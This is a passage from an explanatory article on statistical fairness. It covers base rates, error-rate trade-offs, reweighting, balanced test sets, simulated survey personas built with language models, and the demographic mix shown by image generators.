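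Removing that gap creates another difference between the groups. If the developer lowers B's false positive rate to 4.4% and keeps its PPV at 60%, B's true positive rate falls to 15.6%, so the model finds 47 of the 300 ill people instead of 180. If a better model achieved a 60% true positive rate and a 4.4% false positive rate in both groups, a flagged person would have an 85% chance of being ill in B, compared with 60% in A.

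In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Matching the two groups' false positive rates while keeping the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of defendants labelled high-risk who reoffend, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that letting the PPVs differ may be better in at least some cases, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. Even a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates.

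Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and people without the outcome also have the same average score in both groups. The last two adapt equalized odds from yes-or-no decisions to scores. All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

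The reason takes a few lines. Let *y* be the average score of ill people and *x* the average score of healthy people. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

In the town, p/(1 − p) is 1/9 for A and 3/7 for B. The same *x* and *y* can satisfy both equations only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judgements as well as algorithms. It also applies to models that don't use a person's group as an input, so deleting race or sex from the inputs does not avoid the conflict.

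### Making outcomes equally common in every group

The conflict disappears when base rates are equal, so a developer might try to equalise them in the training data. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) does this by giving each example a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number of people in that group with the same outcome.

Among 1,000 residents of the town, an ill person from A counts 900/90 = 10 times and a healthy one 1.11 times. An ill person from B counts 3.33 times and a healthy one 1.43 times. The weighted data contain 900 ill and 900 healthy people from A, and 100 of each from B. This form of joint balancing keeps B's 10% share but sets the illness rate to 50% in both groups.

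Yu and colleagues show that, given ordinary training and some simplifying assumptions, equal outcome rates across groups in the weighted data are necessary for equalized odds. If that rate is 50%, the average scores of ill and healthy people in the training data also sum to 1 in every group. Large inequalities are still possible, because the averages could be 0.8 and 0.2 in one group but 0.6 and 0.4 in another, where the model would be much worse at telling ill people from healthy ones.

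They tested FairBalance with logistic regression on eight datasets, using sex, race or age to define the groups. The error gap in the table is half the largest difference between groups in the sum of their true and false positive rates. The score gap is calculated the same way, with average scores in place of the rates. Zero is best for both. Each cell gives the result before and after FairBalance.

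| Predicted outcome | Accuracy | Error gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.14 → 0.03 | 0.14 → 0.02 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.31 → 0.05 | 0.15 → 0.02 |
| Heart disease | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.07 | 0.08 → 0.05 |
| Opening a bank deposit | 0.90 → 0.84 | 0.09 → 0.02 | 0.08 → 0.01 |
| Good credit | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.29 → 0.15 | 0.18 → 0.09 |
| Credit card default | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.06 → 0.13 | 0.08 → 0.01 |
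| Passing Portuguese | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Passing mathematics | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.03 |

AUC never changed by more than 0.01. FairBalance greatly reduced the error gap between groups for income, reoffending and bank deposits, but for credit card default it doubled the gap and lowered accuracy by 12 points. The original credit card model probably predicted that nearly everyone would pay, so its decisions could differ little between groups. Joint balancing with the original totals, an older method, kept accuracy at 0.81 on that dataset with an error gap of 0.05. On the COMPAS reoffending data, it gave a gap of 0.07 with no loss of accuracy, so most of the benefit there did not require a 50% outcome rate.

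FairBalance also worsens calibration, by a different amount in each group. If a model learned the weighted data from the town perfectly, a score of 0.5 would mean a 10% risk for someone in A and a 30% risk for someone in B. A score of 0.8 would mean 31% and 63%. Correcting the scores with each group's base rate, as after class balancing, would restore the probabilities, but it would also bring back the difference between the groups that FairBalance had removed. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy and AUC, but not calibration.

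Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, treat how far to even out the groups as a setting to tune. In their bank data, 3.5% of the records for customers aged 50 and over are fraudulent, compared with 1.0% for younger customers. They searched for the best mix of groups and outcomes for each of five models, and the resulting mixes closed between 54% and 100% of the gap in outcome rates.

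The fairness measure is the ratio of the groups' flag rates, and values from 0.8 to 1.2 count as acceptable. A perfect fraud detector would flag older customers 3.5 times as often, so it would fail this test. The search also scored each model on resampled data, so its results do not show how well the chosen models would work at the real fraud rates.

### The case for keeping a real difference

A false probability can lead to a worse decision even if it is the same for every group. Suppose a developer evens out the town's illness rates, so that the model predicts 12% for both groups. The predictions would satisfy demographic parity, but for every 1,000 people in B, the model would predict 120 ill people when there are actually 300. A health service that built clinics according to this forecast would provide only 40% of what B, the sicker group, needs.

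Knowing a person's group can also help to correct other errors. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) cites medical research in which models that ignored race were worse at correcting for racial disparities than models that used it.

In criminal justice, the case for keeping the differences rests on public safety. Its defenders say that more Black defendants have high risk scores partly because more of them have prior arrests, which predict reoffending. Equalising error rates, they argue, would mean releasing some people who are more dangerous than others the court detains. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes this position and argues against it.

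### When the record creates or hides a difference

The opposing argument is that a recorded base rate reflects both how often something happens and how often someone records it. In the table, each group has 1,000 people, and the police do not catch everyone who reoffends.

| | People who reoffend | Share the police arrest | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal behaviour, group C | 300 | 30% | 9% |
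| Equal behaviour, group D | 300 | 60% | 18% |
| Unequal behaviour, group C | 200 | 60% | 12% |
| Unequal behaviour, group D | 300 | 40% | 12% |

In the first two rows, groups C and D behave identically, but D appears twice as dangerous in the arrest records. Checking the model against the same records would not expose the problem, because a model that predicted every arrest correctly would be calibrated and satisfy equalized odds on that data. But it would identify only 30% of the people who actually reoffended in C, compared with 60% in D, so reoffenders in D would be twice as likely to face the consequences of being flagged.

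Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that if the outcome data are biased, a fairness constraint that lowers measured accuracy may only be moving predictions away from biased records. Using causal methods, they find racial bias in the COMPAS data and report that common models amplify it. They conclude that fairness need not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters.

How far this holds depends on the offence. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for crimes that police actively look for, such as drug and traffic offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and that reliable data exist only on arrests. But for violent crime, Fogliato and colleagues point to earlier research in which the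 racial make-up of offenders described by victims roughly matched that of people arrested.

Fogliato and colleagues also analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For assault and robbery, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may devote fewer resources to Black victims, or that Black communities may be less willing to cooperate with police because they distrust them.

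As the last two rows of the table show, recorded rates can be equal when the true rates are not, if police catch a smaller share of offenders from the group that offends more. Recorded rates can therefore hide a real difference between groups as well as exaggerate one, so evening them out is no safer as a default than accepting them.

A better remedy is to estimate how many crimes are missing from arrest records. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys to estimate the share of crimes that lead to arrest, separately by offence, age, sex and race. Dividing the number of arrests by that share gives an estimate of the number of crimes. For example, if two groups commit crimes equally often but have 90 and 180 arrests because 30% and 60% of their crimes lead to arrest, the estimate for each is 300 crimes. The method is only as accurate as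 the surveys, but it aims to correct the measurement error without assuming that every difference between groups is false.

### Judging individuals by group statistics

Even an accurate base rate leaves a moral problem, because a person from a group with a high rate may get a higher score because of what other people did. Kleinberg and colleagues give this as the reason for wanting equal average scores across groups among people without the outcome, since those in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to deserve the difference.

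Chouldechova calculates the effect of unequal false positive rates under a simple policy in which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the maximum is one year longer than the minimum, then at the town's false positive rates, people from B who do not reoffend would serve on average 46 days more than those from A.

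Differences in criminal history do not fully account for the racial gap in false positives in the COMPAS data. Among defendants with no recorded reoffending, the odds of a high-risk rating were about 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people. After adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

Defenders of group statistics can reply that every risk estimate judges people by others who resemble them. Estimates based on age or prior arrests also rely on group statistics, and a court that refused to use any would have little basis for estimating risk. Those who object to using race or sex therefore need a reason to single them out. One reason is that people do not choose them, but the same is true of age. A better reason is that errors would further harm a group that has already suffered discrimination.

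The consequences of a high score also matter. A woman wrongly flagged for breast cancer may need another scan, while a defendant wrongly flagged as high-risk may lose their freedom. Chouldechova notes that some risk tools direct high-risk people towards support instead of punishment. Using a real group difference is easier to defend for these tools, because a false positive may lead to unnecessary help but not a longer sentence.

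A difference can also be accurate and unjust. If B's illness rate is high because its members live in damp, polluted housing, changing the rate in the data would hide the harm. Keeping an accurate estimate does not oblige anyone to apply the same cutoff to both groups or to charge B's members more for insurance. Those choices require a judgement about who should bear the burden, which cannot be derived from the base rate.

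### Language models that treat everyone the same

The same choice arises when someone asks a language model about groups. Wang and colleagues use the term "difference awareness" for a model's ability to treat groups differently when it should. They found that 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for treating groups differently and half call for treating them the same. Four sets are descriptive, with questions about facts such as US law. For example, a shop that bans headwear might refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but would have to accommodate a hijab. The other four are normative, with questions that depend on values, such as whether to make an effort to recruit more Black managers.

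The difference score is the share of correct answers a model gives on questions that require distinguishing between groups. The context score is the number of correct distinctions divided by the total number of correct and unwarranted distinctions, which prevents a model from doing well by treating groups differently everywhere.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better context scores, but not better difference scores. Instructions to avoid bias lowered the difference score in nearly every case, and some models changed correct answers to wrong ones. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference scores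 but lowered context scores.

The descriptive results are stronger evidence of error than the normative ones, because someone who opposes affirmative action could reject the answer treated as correct on a normative question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the sets that fit their purpose.

Two 2026 follow-ups tried to improve the models. One of them, *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), asked models to judge whether a question required recognising a group difference, without answering it. Llama-3-8B classified 88.6% of the questions as requiring it, although only about half did. Models can therefore overuse group differences as well as ignore them, depending on the task.

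Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. All of the gain came from questions that called for equal treatment, where accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6%, while accuracy on the others stayed at about 65%. Accuracy reached 97% on the normative sets but only 65% on the descriptive ones, perhaps because many normative questions are rewordings of a few scenarios and the training and test questions came from the same sets.

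After the first round of training, a model sometimes gave better answers but worse explanations. For example, it correctly accepted that a Catholic diocese could favour Catholics for a religious post, but justified this with the claim that Catholics had superior moral understanding. Further training on safer explanations reduced such cases by 72.6%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They used a two-step prompt, in which a model first decides whether the groups should be treated differently and then answers. This prompt gave the highest difference score in 28 of 40 comparisons, which covered ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four normative sets.

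But the first step was often badly wrong. Llama-3-8B chose different treatment for at least 98.9% of the questions in every set, when the correct share was half. GPT-5.6-Luna chose it for between 11% and 97%, depending on the set. Some of the higher difference scores may therefore reflect a general push towards treating groups differently. When the researchers supplied the correct first-step decision, the final answers improved on the recruitment and cultural appropriation sets but hardly changed on the two sets about harmful stereotypes and statements.

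Developers who train models to treat groups alike can check for overcorrection with questions that require a distinction between groups. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) makes this check with 1,121 questions that require a distinction by race or sex and 698 that require equal treatment.

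## When must data match a population's proportions?

Some results describe a whole population, such as the share of voters who support a policy, the error rate of a model in use or the outcome of a simulated election. Each is an average over groups, and it is right only if every group counts in proportion to its size. The data can have different proportions from the population if analysts can correct for the difference afterwards.

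### What weighting restores and what it costs

Suppose 90% of a population belongs to group A, where 60% support a policy, and 10% belongs to group B, where 20% do. Overall support is 56% (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%). A pollster who interviews 500 people from each group and takes a plain average gets 40% and wrongly concludes that only a minority supports the policy.

Reweighting corrects this with the same weights as in the town, 1.8 for A (0.9/0.5) and 0.2 for B (0.1/0.5). The 300 supporters from A then count as 540 and the 100 from B as 20, so estimated support is 560 out of 1,000, or 56%.

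The cost is precision. The statistician Leslie Kish measured it with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted interviews that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the balanced sample this is 1,000² / (500 × 1.8² + 500 × 0.2²), or about 610. The pollster loses the equivalent of 390 interviews because half of the interviews were with a group that counts for only a tenth of the result. In return, B has 500 respondents instead of 100. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points.

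| 1,000 interviews | Overall support | Support in A | Support in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate (900 and 100) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Balanced, then weighted (500 and 500) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Real surveys often lose more of their effective sample size, because they weight for several reasons at once. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, calculate that the 8,693 respondents of the Korea Media Panel Survey have an effective sample size of about 2,961.

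Pollsters accept the drawbacks of a disproportionate sample when they want to study a small group. In one Pew Research Center survey, 291 of 2,254 respondents were Hispanic. That proportion was close to the Hispanic share of the US population, but 291 people were too few for a detailed analysis, so in a later survey the pollsters gave Hispanic people a higher chance of selection.

If only the overall figure matters, the best division follows a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Each group's share of the interviews should be proportional to its share of the population multiplied by the standard deviation of its answers. The standard deviations here are 0.49 for A and 0.40 for B, so B should get 83 of the 1,000 interviews. That is slightly fewer than its proportionate 100, because people in B agree with one another more. (The formula for dividing training data favours small groups more,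 because sampling errors in different groups partly cancel out in an overall average, while prediction errors add up.)

### When weights cannot repair a sample

Weights are only as accurate as the population figures used to calculate them. If the pollster wrongly believes that B makes up 30% of the population, the weighted estimate is 48%, which is again short of a majority. If the sample contains nobody from B, the estimate is 60%, and weighting cannot correct it.

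Weighting also assumes that a group's respondents resemble the rest of the group. A survey that matches the population overall can still misrepresent a subgroup that the weights did not take into account. Tufts University's *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* gives an example from the CES, a very large US survey. Of the CES respondents who had been victims of crime, 13.5% were Black, compared with 26% of victims in the FBI's figures. Part of that gap may come from different definitions, since the FBI counts crimes reported to the police.

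Matching a population's proportions also becomes harder as the number of attributes grows. Two sexes, seven age bands, five levels of education and 17 regions make 1,190 combinations, so a survey of 1,000 people must leave some of them empty. Survey statisticians usually respond with raking, which adjusts respondents' weights until the totals for each attribute match the population's but does not ensure that the combinations match too.

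Correcting a sample's proportions for one attribute can distort them for another. Suppose half of a population is under 45 and half lives in cities. A sample of 100 people has 50 city dwellers but only 20 people under 45, 16 of whom live in cities. Weighting the younger people to count as half of the sample raises the share of city dwellers from 50% to 61%.

*Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling* (Hauptmann and Kramer, 2026) addresses this problem with a method that discards unrepresentative records but puts less emphasis on the most distorted attributes. The method keeps more of the data but leaves those attributes partly uncorrected. In tests on eight datasets, it made no significant difference to the accuracy of models trained on the remaining data.

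### Balanced test sets and real error rates

The same arithmetic applies to test results. Take a diagnostic test with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of ill people, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of healthy people. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill, also depends on the base rate π:

positive predictive value = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

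In a balanced evaluation set, a medical test flags 450 of 500 ill people and 50 of 500 healthy ones, so 90% of its flags are correct. Among 10,000 patients, 2% of whom are ill, it flags 180 of the 200 ill people and 980 of the 9,800 healthy ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct.

| Measure | Balanced test set | 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
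| Positive predictive value | 90% | 16% |
| Negative predictive value (share of cleared people who are healthy) | 90% | 99.8% |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.80 | 0.24 |

*Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for software that reads prostate biopsies, warns that the last three measures depend on how common the disease is in the test data. AUC does not depend on this, so it is useful for comparing models across datasets but does not show how far to trust an alert. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), adding healthy cases until the base rate fell from 50% to 5% left the AUC unchanged but cut the positive predictive value from 94.4% to 47.2%.

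Developers can badly overestimate a detector's precision if they test it on data with a higher proportion of positive cases than the population where it will be used. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) compares one detector's results on three collections of data, in which its target made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of cases. In the first two, an average of 95.5% of its detections were correct. In the third, only 18.3% were, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicts. The detector wrongly flagged 36% of negative cases throughout, but the first two collections had few or no negative cases, so few of these errors appeared.

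A small difference on a balanced test can also become large in use. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alerts would be correct, but only 13% of the combination's. On balanced data, the same error rates would make both look reliable, with 99% and 94% of their alerts correct.

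Balanced test sets are still necessary because realistic ones contain too few rare cases. *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI* describes a model that detects an unusual artery in knee scans. The artery was present in 37.7% of scans in a deliberately enriched dataset and 6.0% in a more realistic one. Sensitivity and AUC stayed high in the realistic data, while the positive predictive value fell. But the realistic data had only 37 positive scans, so a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

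Testing each group separately makes the shortage of ill people worse. If 2% of people are ill in every group, a proportionate test set of 1,000 people contains about 20 ill people, and only two of them come from a group that makes up 10% of the population. A test set with 250 people in each combination of group and outcome would measure sensitivity to within about 2 points in both groups. The developer can then use each group's real base rate to calculate the predictive values, and weight the groups by size to get the overall error rate.

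As with the correction of predicted risks, this works only if the test data differ from the population in their frequencies alone. A test set of severe cases and obviously healthy volunteers would make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. The false positive rate also needs a precise estimate when the outcome is rare. With 90% sensitivity and a 2% base rate, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 2% lowers the positive predictive value from 65% to 48%.

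### Who should be in a simulated population?

Researchers and companies also use language models in place of survey respondents. They give a model a description of an invented person, called a persona, and ask it to answer as that person would. The method is cheap. In July 2026 Kim and Cho paid about $25 to have Gemini 3.5 Flash answer a questionnaire as roughly 8,000 personas.

As in a real survey, the simulated level of support for a policy is an average of the support among each group's personas, weighted by the group's share of all personas. Developers can take the shares from a census, but the levels of support come from the model.

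Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens when a model also invents some of the population's characteristics. They began with 1,000 personas for each US state and drew age, sex and race from census data that record how these attributes combine. Language models then added more and more detail, from income and occupation to political views and leisure interests. In another version, the models wrote a free-form description of each person. The researchers used the personas to simulate the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

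The personas with only census attributes came closest to the real results. As the models added detail, the simulated voters moved left. In one simulation of the 2024 election with Llama 3.1 70B, every state voted Democratic. The extra detail also made the personas more likely to choose an environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one and *La La Land* over *Transformers*, although there were no real answers to compare these choices with.

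The drift may have arisen partly because the invented lives were unusually happy, described with many words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and few signs of hardship. Another possible reason is that the models generated the personas' politics, with no requirement to match the real shares of Democrats and Republicans. The direction of the error depends on the model, since Yi-34B leaned strongly to the right. These models are now old, so the size of the drift may have changed.

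Drawing every attribute from official data is hard because most census tables cover only one or a few attributes. Li and colleagues note that sampling each attribute separately can produce someone who earns $500,000 a year but cannot afford health insurance. A population sampled this way may still have the right number of high earners and the right number of uninsured people.

Two main methods produce better combinations of traits. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) selects personas so that the whole set matches real distributions of traits. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the links between traits from a database of more than 11,000 studies of human subjects. Its personas did well at simulating belief in misinformation and attitudes to AI tools, but results on income redistribution were mixed.

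### Right proportions, wrong opinions

A simulated population can have the right mix of people and still give the wrong answers. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) created 640 Korean personas, with equal numbers in every combination of sex, age, education and region. They had six models answer eight policy questions as these personas and compared the results with two national surveys. The models' average errors ranged from 23 to 31 percentage points.

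Part of this error could have come from using balanced personas, since the groups in the Korean population differ in size. The researchers reweighted the answers of one model, GPT-6-sol, to the four environmental questions to match the population's actual proportions. The average error within demographic groups fell only from 25.0 to 24.2 points.

Reweighting could not have helped much, because a weighted average always lies between the values for the groups. On a question about housing policy, 98% of male personas and 98% of female personas preferred looser income limits for loans, so any mix of the two would also give 98%. In the real survey, 50% of men and 57% of women preferred looser limits.

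The differences between groups were no more reliable. When one group supported a position more than another in the surveys, GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. The personas also varied too little within groups. Two personas with the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options on the original questionnaire 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people.

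Jang and colleagues also removed information from the personas to see what it contributed.

| Instructions to GPT-6-sol | Average error |
|---|---|
| No persona | 41 points |
| "You are a South Korean citizen" | 39 points |
| Sex, age, education and region | 30 points |
| The same, with a life story | 31 points |

The demographic details helped, but the invented life story added nothing. This fits Li and colleagues' result, although in their elections the invented details did harm.

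Personas built from real people's details did not reliably reproduce a group's opinions either. In 2017 a South Korean citizens' panel debated whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from the records of real survey respondents, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. The models received each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion. Among panel members who took a side at the start, 57% wanted to resume construction. The simulated shares ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model.

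Kim and Cho found similar errors with personas whose demographic attributes came from official Korean statistics. They asked the personas about their use of eight digital services, such as messaging apps and generative AI, and weighted the answers by sex and age. The estimates were wrong by an average of 17.0 percentage points for Gemini and 13.8 points for K-EXAONE, a Korean model. A random sample of eight people would have an average error of about 14 points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. Simulating more personas would not help, because very little of the error came from chance.

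Some of the errors looked like stereotypes. For example, Gemini underestimated the use of video streaming among people in their sixties by 64 percentage points. Other errors came from the wording of the questions. When the researchers named services such as TikTok in a question about short videos, the share of Gemini's personas who said they watched such videos rose from 32% to 77%.

Real answers can correct much of this, but they also reduce the need for personas. Kim and Cho used answers from 2,598 real respondents to estimate and correct for each model's errors. For groups defined by sex and age, the average error fell from 18.3 to 4.9 points with Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 points with K-EXAONE. Using the same answers directly, without personas, gave an error of 3.6 points. The corrected personas were more accurate only when there were fewer than roughly 250 to 860 real responses, and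 then by at most 2.3 points.

A balanced set of personas may still suit a different purpose. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments on a disputed question instead of predicting public opinion. Coverage would then matter more than proportions. However, the researchers had no data to test whether the arguments reflect those of real groups.

### Which answers go together

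Correct figures for each question don't show how many people gave a particular combination of answers. If 50% of people support a carbon tax and 50% support a new motorway, the share who support both could be anything from 0% to 50%. A party looking for voters who want both policies needs to know that share, but a pollster who reports the two figures separately does not.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated respondents, includes a baseline that uses no language model and draws each answer independently from the real distribution for that question. No other baseline reproduces the individual distributions more closely, or the correlations between answers less closely.

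Language models tend to link opinions too closely when simulating survey respondents. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested three models with personas matched to US survey respondents. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. A persona described as a strong Republican took the party's side on nearly everything, whereas many real voters hold mixed views.

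Even after the researchers adjusted the answers so that the overall distribution for every question was correct, correlations between unrelated opinions were 1.54 times the human level for one model and 2.43 times for another.

Making the answers more random weakens the correlations, but it also makes each persona less consistent than a real person. Bang and colleagues compared the personas with people who had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. With the usual ways of adding variety, one model's personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent as those people. The researchers instead gave each persona lasting traits, including its level of interest in politics and particular issues on which it disagreed with its party. When personas were about as consistent as real people, this method had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of model and survey, though the error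 was still larger than the difference between two human samples.

Fine-tuning a model on a group's writing can improve its match to the group's answers on individual questions but worsen its match to the correlations between those answers. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, simulated ten demographic groups answering the World Values Survey. A small model fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums for each group generally matched individual answers better than the same model with persona instructions, but it was worse at reproducing how answers to different questions were correlated. Its pattern of correlations had a correlation of 0.09 with the real pattern, compared with 0.16 for the persona instructions and 0.999 between two halves of the real survey.

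Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, handle answer proportions separately from the links between answers. One model learns how often people choose each answer, and a second learns from complete questionnaires and generates new ones. The method then reweights the generated questionnaires until the total for each answer matches the first model's estimate. This is much like raking a survey, and it largely preserves the links between answers because each questionnaire stays whole.

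The table gives results for a 9-billion-parameter model on European countries absent from its training data. The first error compares the distributions of answers to single questions. The second compares Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions. Zero is best for both.

| Training | Error on single questions | Error in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 0.014 | 0.493 |
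| Questions in sequence | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| Both models combined by reweighting | 0.014 | 0.028 |

The combined method needs complete questionnaires from real people, but not necessarily many. In a separate test with new questions and only 1,000 training respondents, its error in consistency was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for training on one question at a time.

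## Which mix of people should a generative model show?

A survey figure can be checked against a real population, but a single generated picture of "a CEO" can't be wrong in the same way, since CEOs of every description exist. The prompt doesn't specify sex, age or skin colour, so the model has to fill them in. A pattern appears only in the distribution of pictures over many requests.

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) measured this pattern with four prompts that don't specify appearance, such as "a person" and "someone". Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 each generated 400 pictures per prompt. Face-analysis software classified 93.7% of Gemini's people as women, 70.6% of GPT's as men, and over 96% of all the people as white. GPT's results also depended on the wording. "A human being" produced 99.2% men, while "someone" produced 72.5% women. No population statistic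 could justify both figures, because the two phrases describe the same people.

### Four possible targets

A set of pictures can be called skewed only relative to a reference distribution, the mix of attributes it is judged against. The main candidates are equal shares, current statistics, the user's own choice and, for some prompts, historical fact.

The best argument for showing groups in equal shares is that it avoids repeating past exclusion in new pictures. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, note that only 5% of US lawyers are Black. If a generator matched this figure, a child who asked for a picture of a lawyer would see a Black lawyer about once in 20 attempts. The main objection is that equal shares misrepresent the world. About 4% of US construction workers are women, so a set of pictures in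 which half were women would mislead anyone who took it as an accurate picture of the workforce.

Equal shares also depend on the choice of categories. If the groups are white, Black, Asian and Hispanic, equal shares would make 25% of the people Asian. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) uses seven groups, three of which are Asian (East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian), so equal shares would make 43% of the people Asian.

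Current statistics offer a standard that anyone can check, and pictures that match them do not mislead. But such pictures can help keep an unequal profession unequal, and someone still has to choose which population the statistics cover. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorts jobs by the share of women in Finland and notes that some would fall into a different category elsewhere. Job titles are vague too. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) use a figure of 48% for the share of US scientists who are women, but women make up about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists.

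Sometimes no statistic exists, or the recorded one is unreliable, as arrest rates can be. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) compares pictures with "true" distributions but assigns a 50% chance to traits without good data. It assumes that half of Mexican men have a moustache, which gives a "true" share of 25.5% for all Mexicans.

The case for letting users choose is that they know what the picture is for. A recruitment poster and an illustration for a labour market report may need different mixes of people. But many users express no preference, so the developer still has to set a default, and users who do choose can leave a group out.

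When a prompt refers to particular people, such as the founding fathers of the United States, the model should follow historical fact. Showing groups in equal shares would then be an error, like the racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 that Google's Gemini produced. However, few prompts determine so completely who should be shown, and the model has to recognise which ones do.

Because these targets conflict, *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives models separate scores for equal representation, agreement with real statistics and ability to follow instructions that go against a stereotype. It also combines the scores into one, but no model could get full marks for both equal representation and agreement with real statistics on a job in which 90% of workers are men.

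### Reproducing a statistic or exaggerating it

Skewed pictures don't necessarily mirror society, though a developer might defend them by saying that they do. In the US figures that Gupta and Brown use, 69% of chief executives are men. A model that reproduces this statistic shows a man in 69% of its pictures of CEOs, but a model can learn the same statistic and still show a man every time if it always chooses the most likely appearance.

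*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) compared pictures of people in 75 jobs with labour data. The table gives the share of men in the US workforce, in the pictures from all 13 models, and in those from two of them, Runway's Gen-4 and Amazon's Nova Canvas.

| Jobs | US workforce | All models | Gen-4 | Nova Canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% | 96% | 64% |
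| No strong stereotype | 49.8% | 68.3% | 40% | 44% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% | 4% | 37.5% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes. On average, this was true only of stereotypically male jobs. The pictures contained more men than the workforce in all three categories, which brought the stereotypically female jobs slightly closer to parity. (The paper describes the difference in those jobs as a shortage of men, but its averages show a surplus.)

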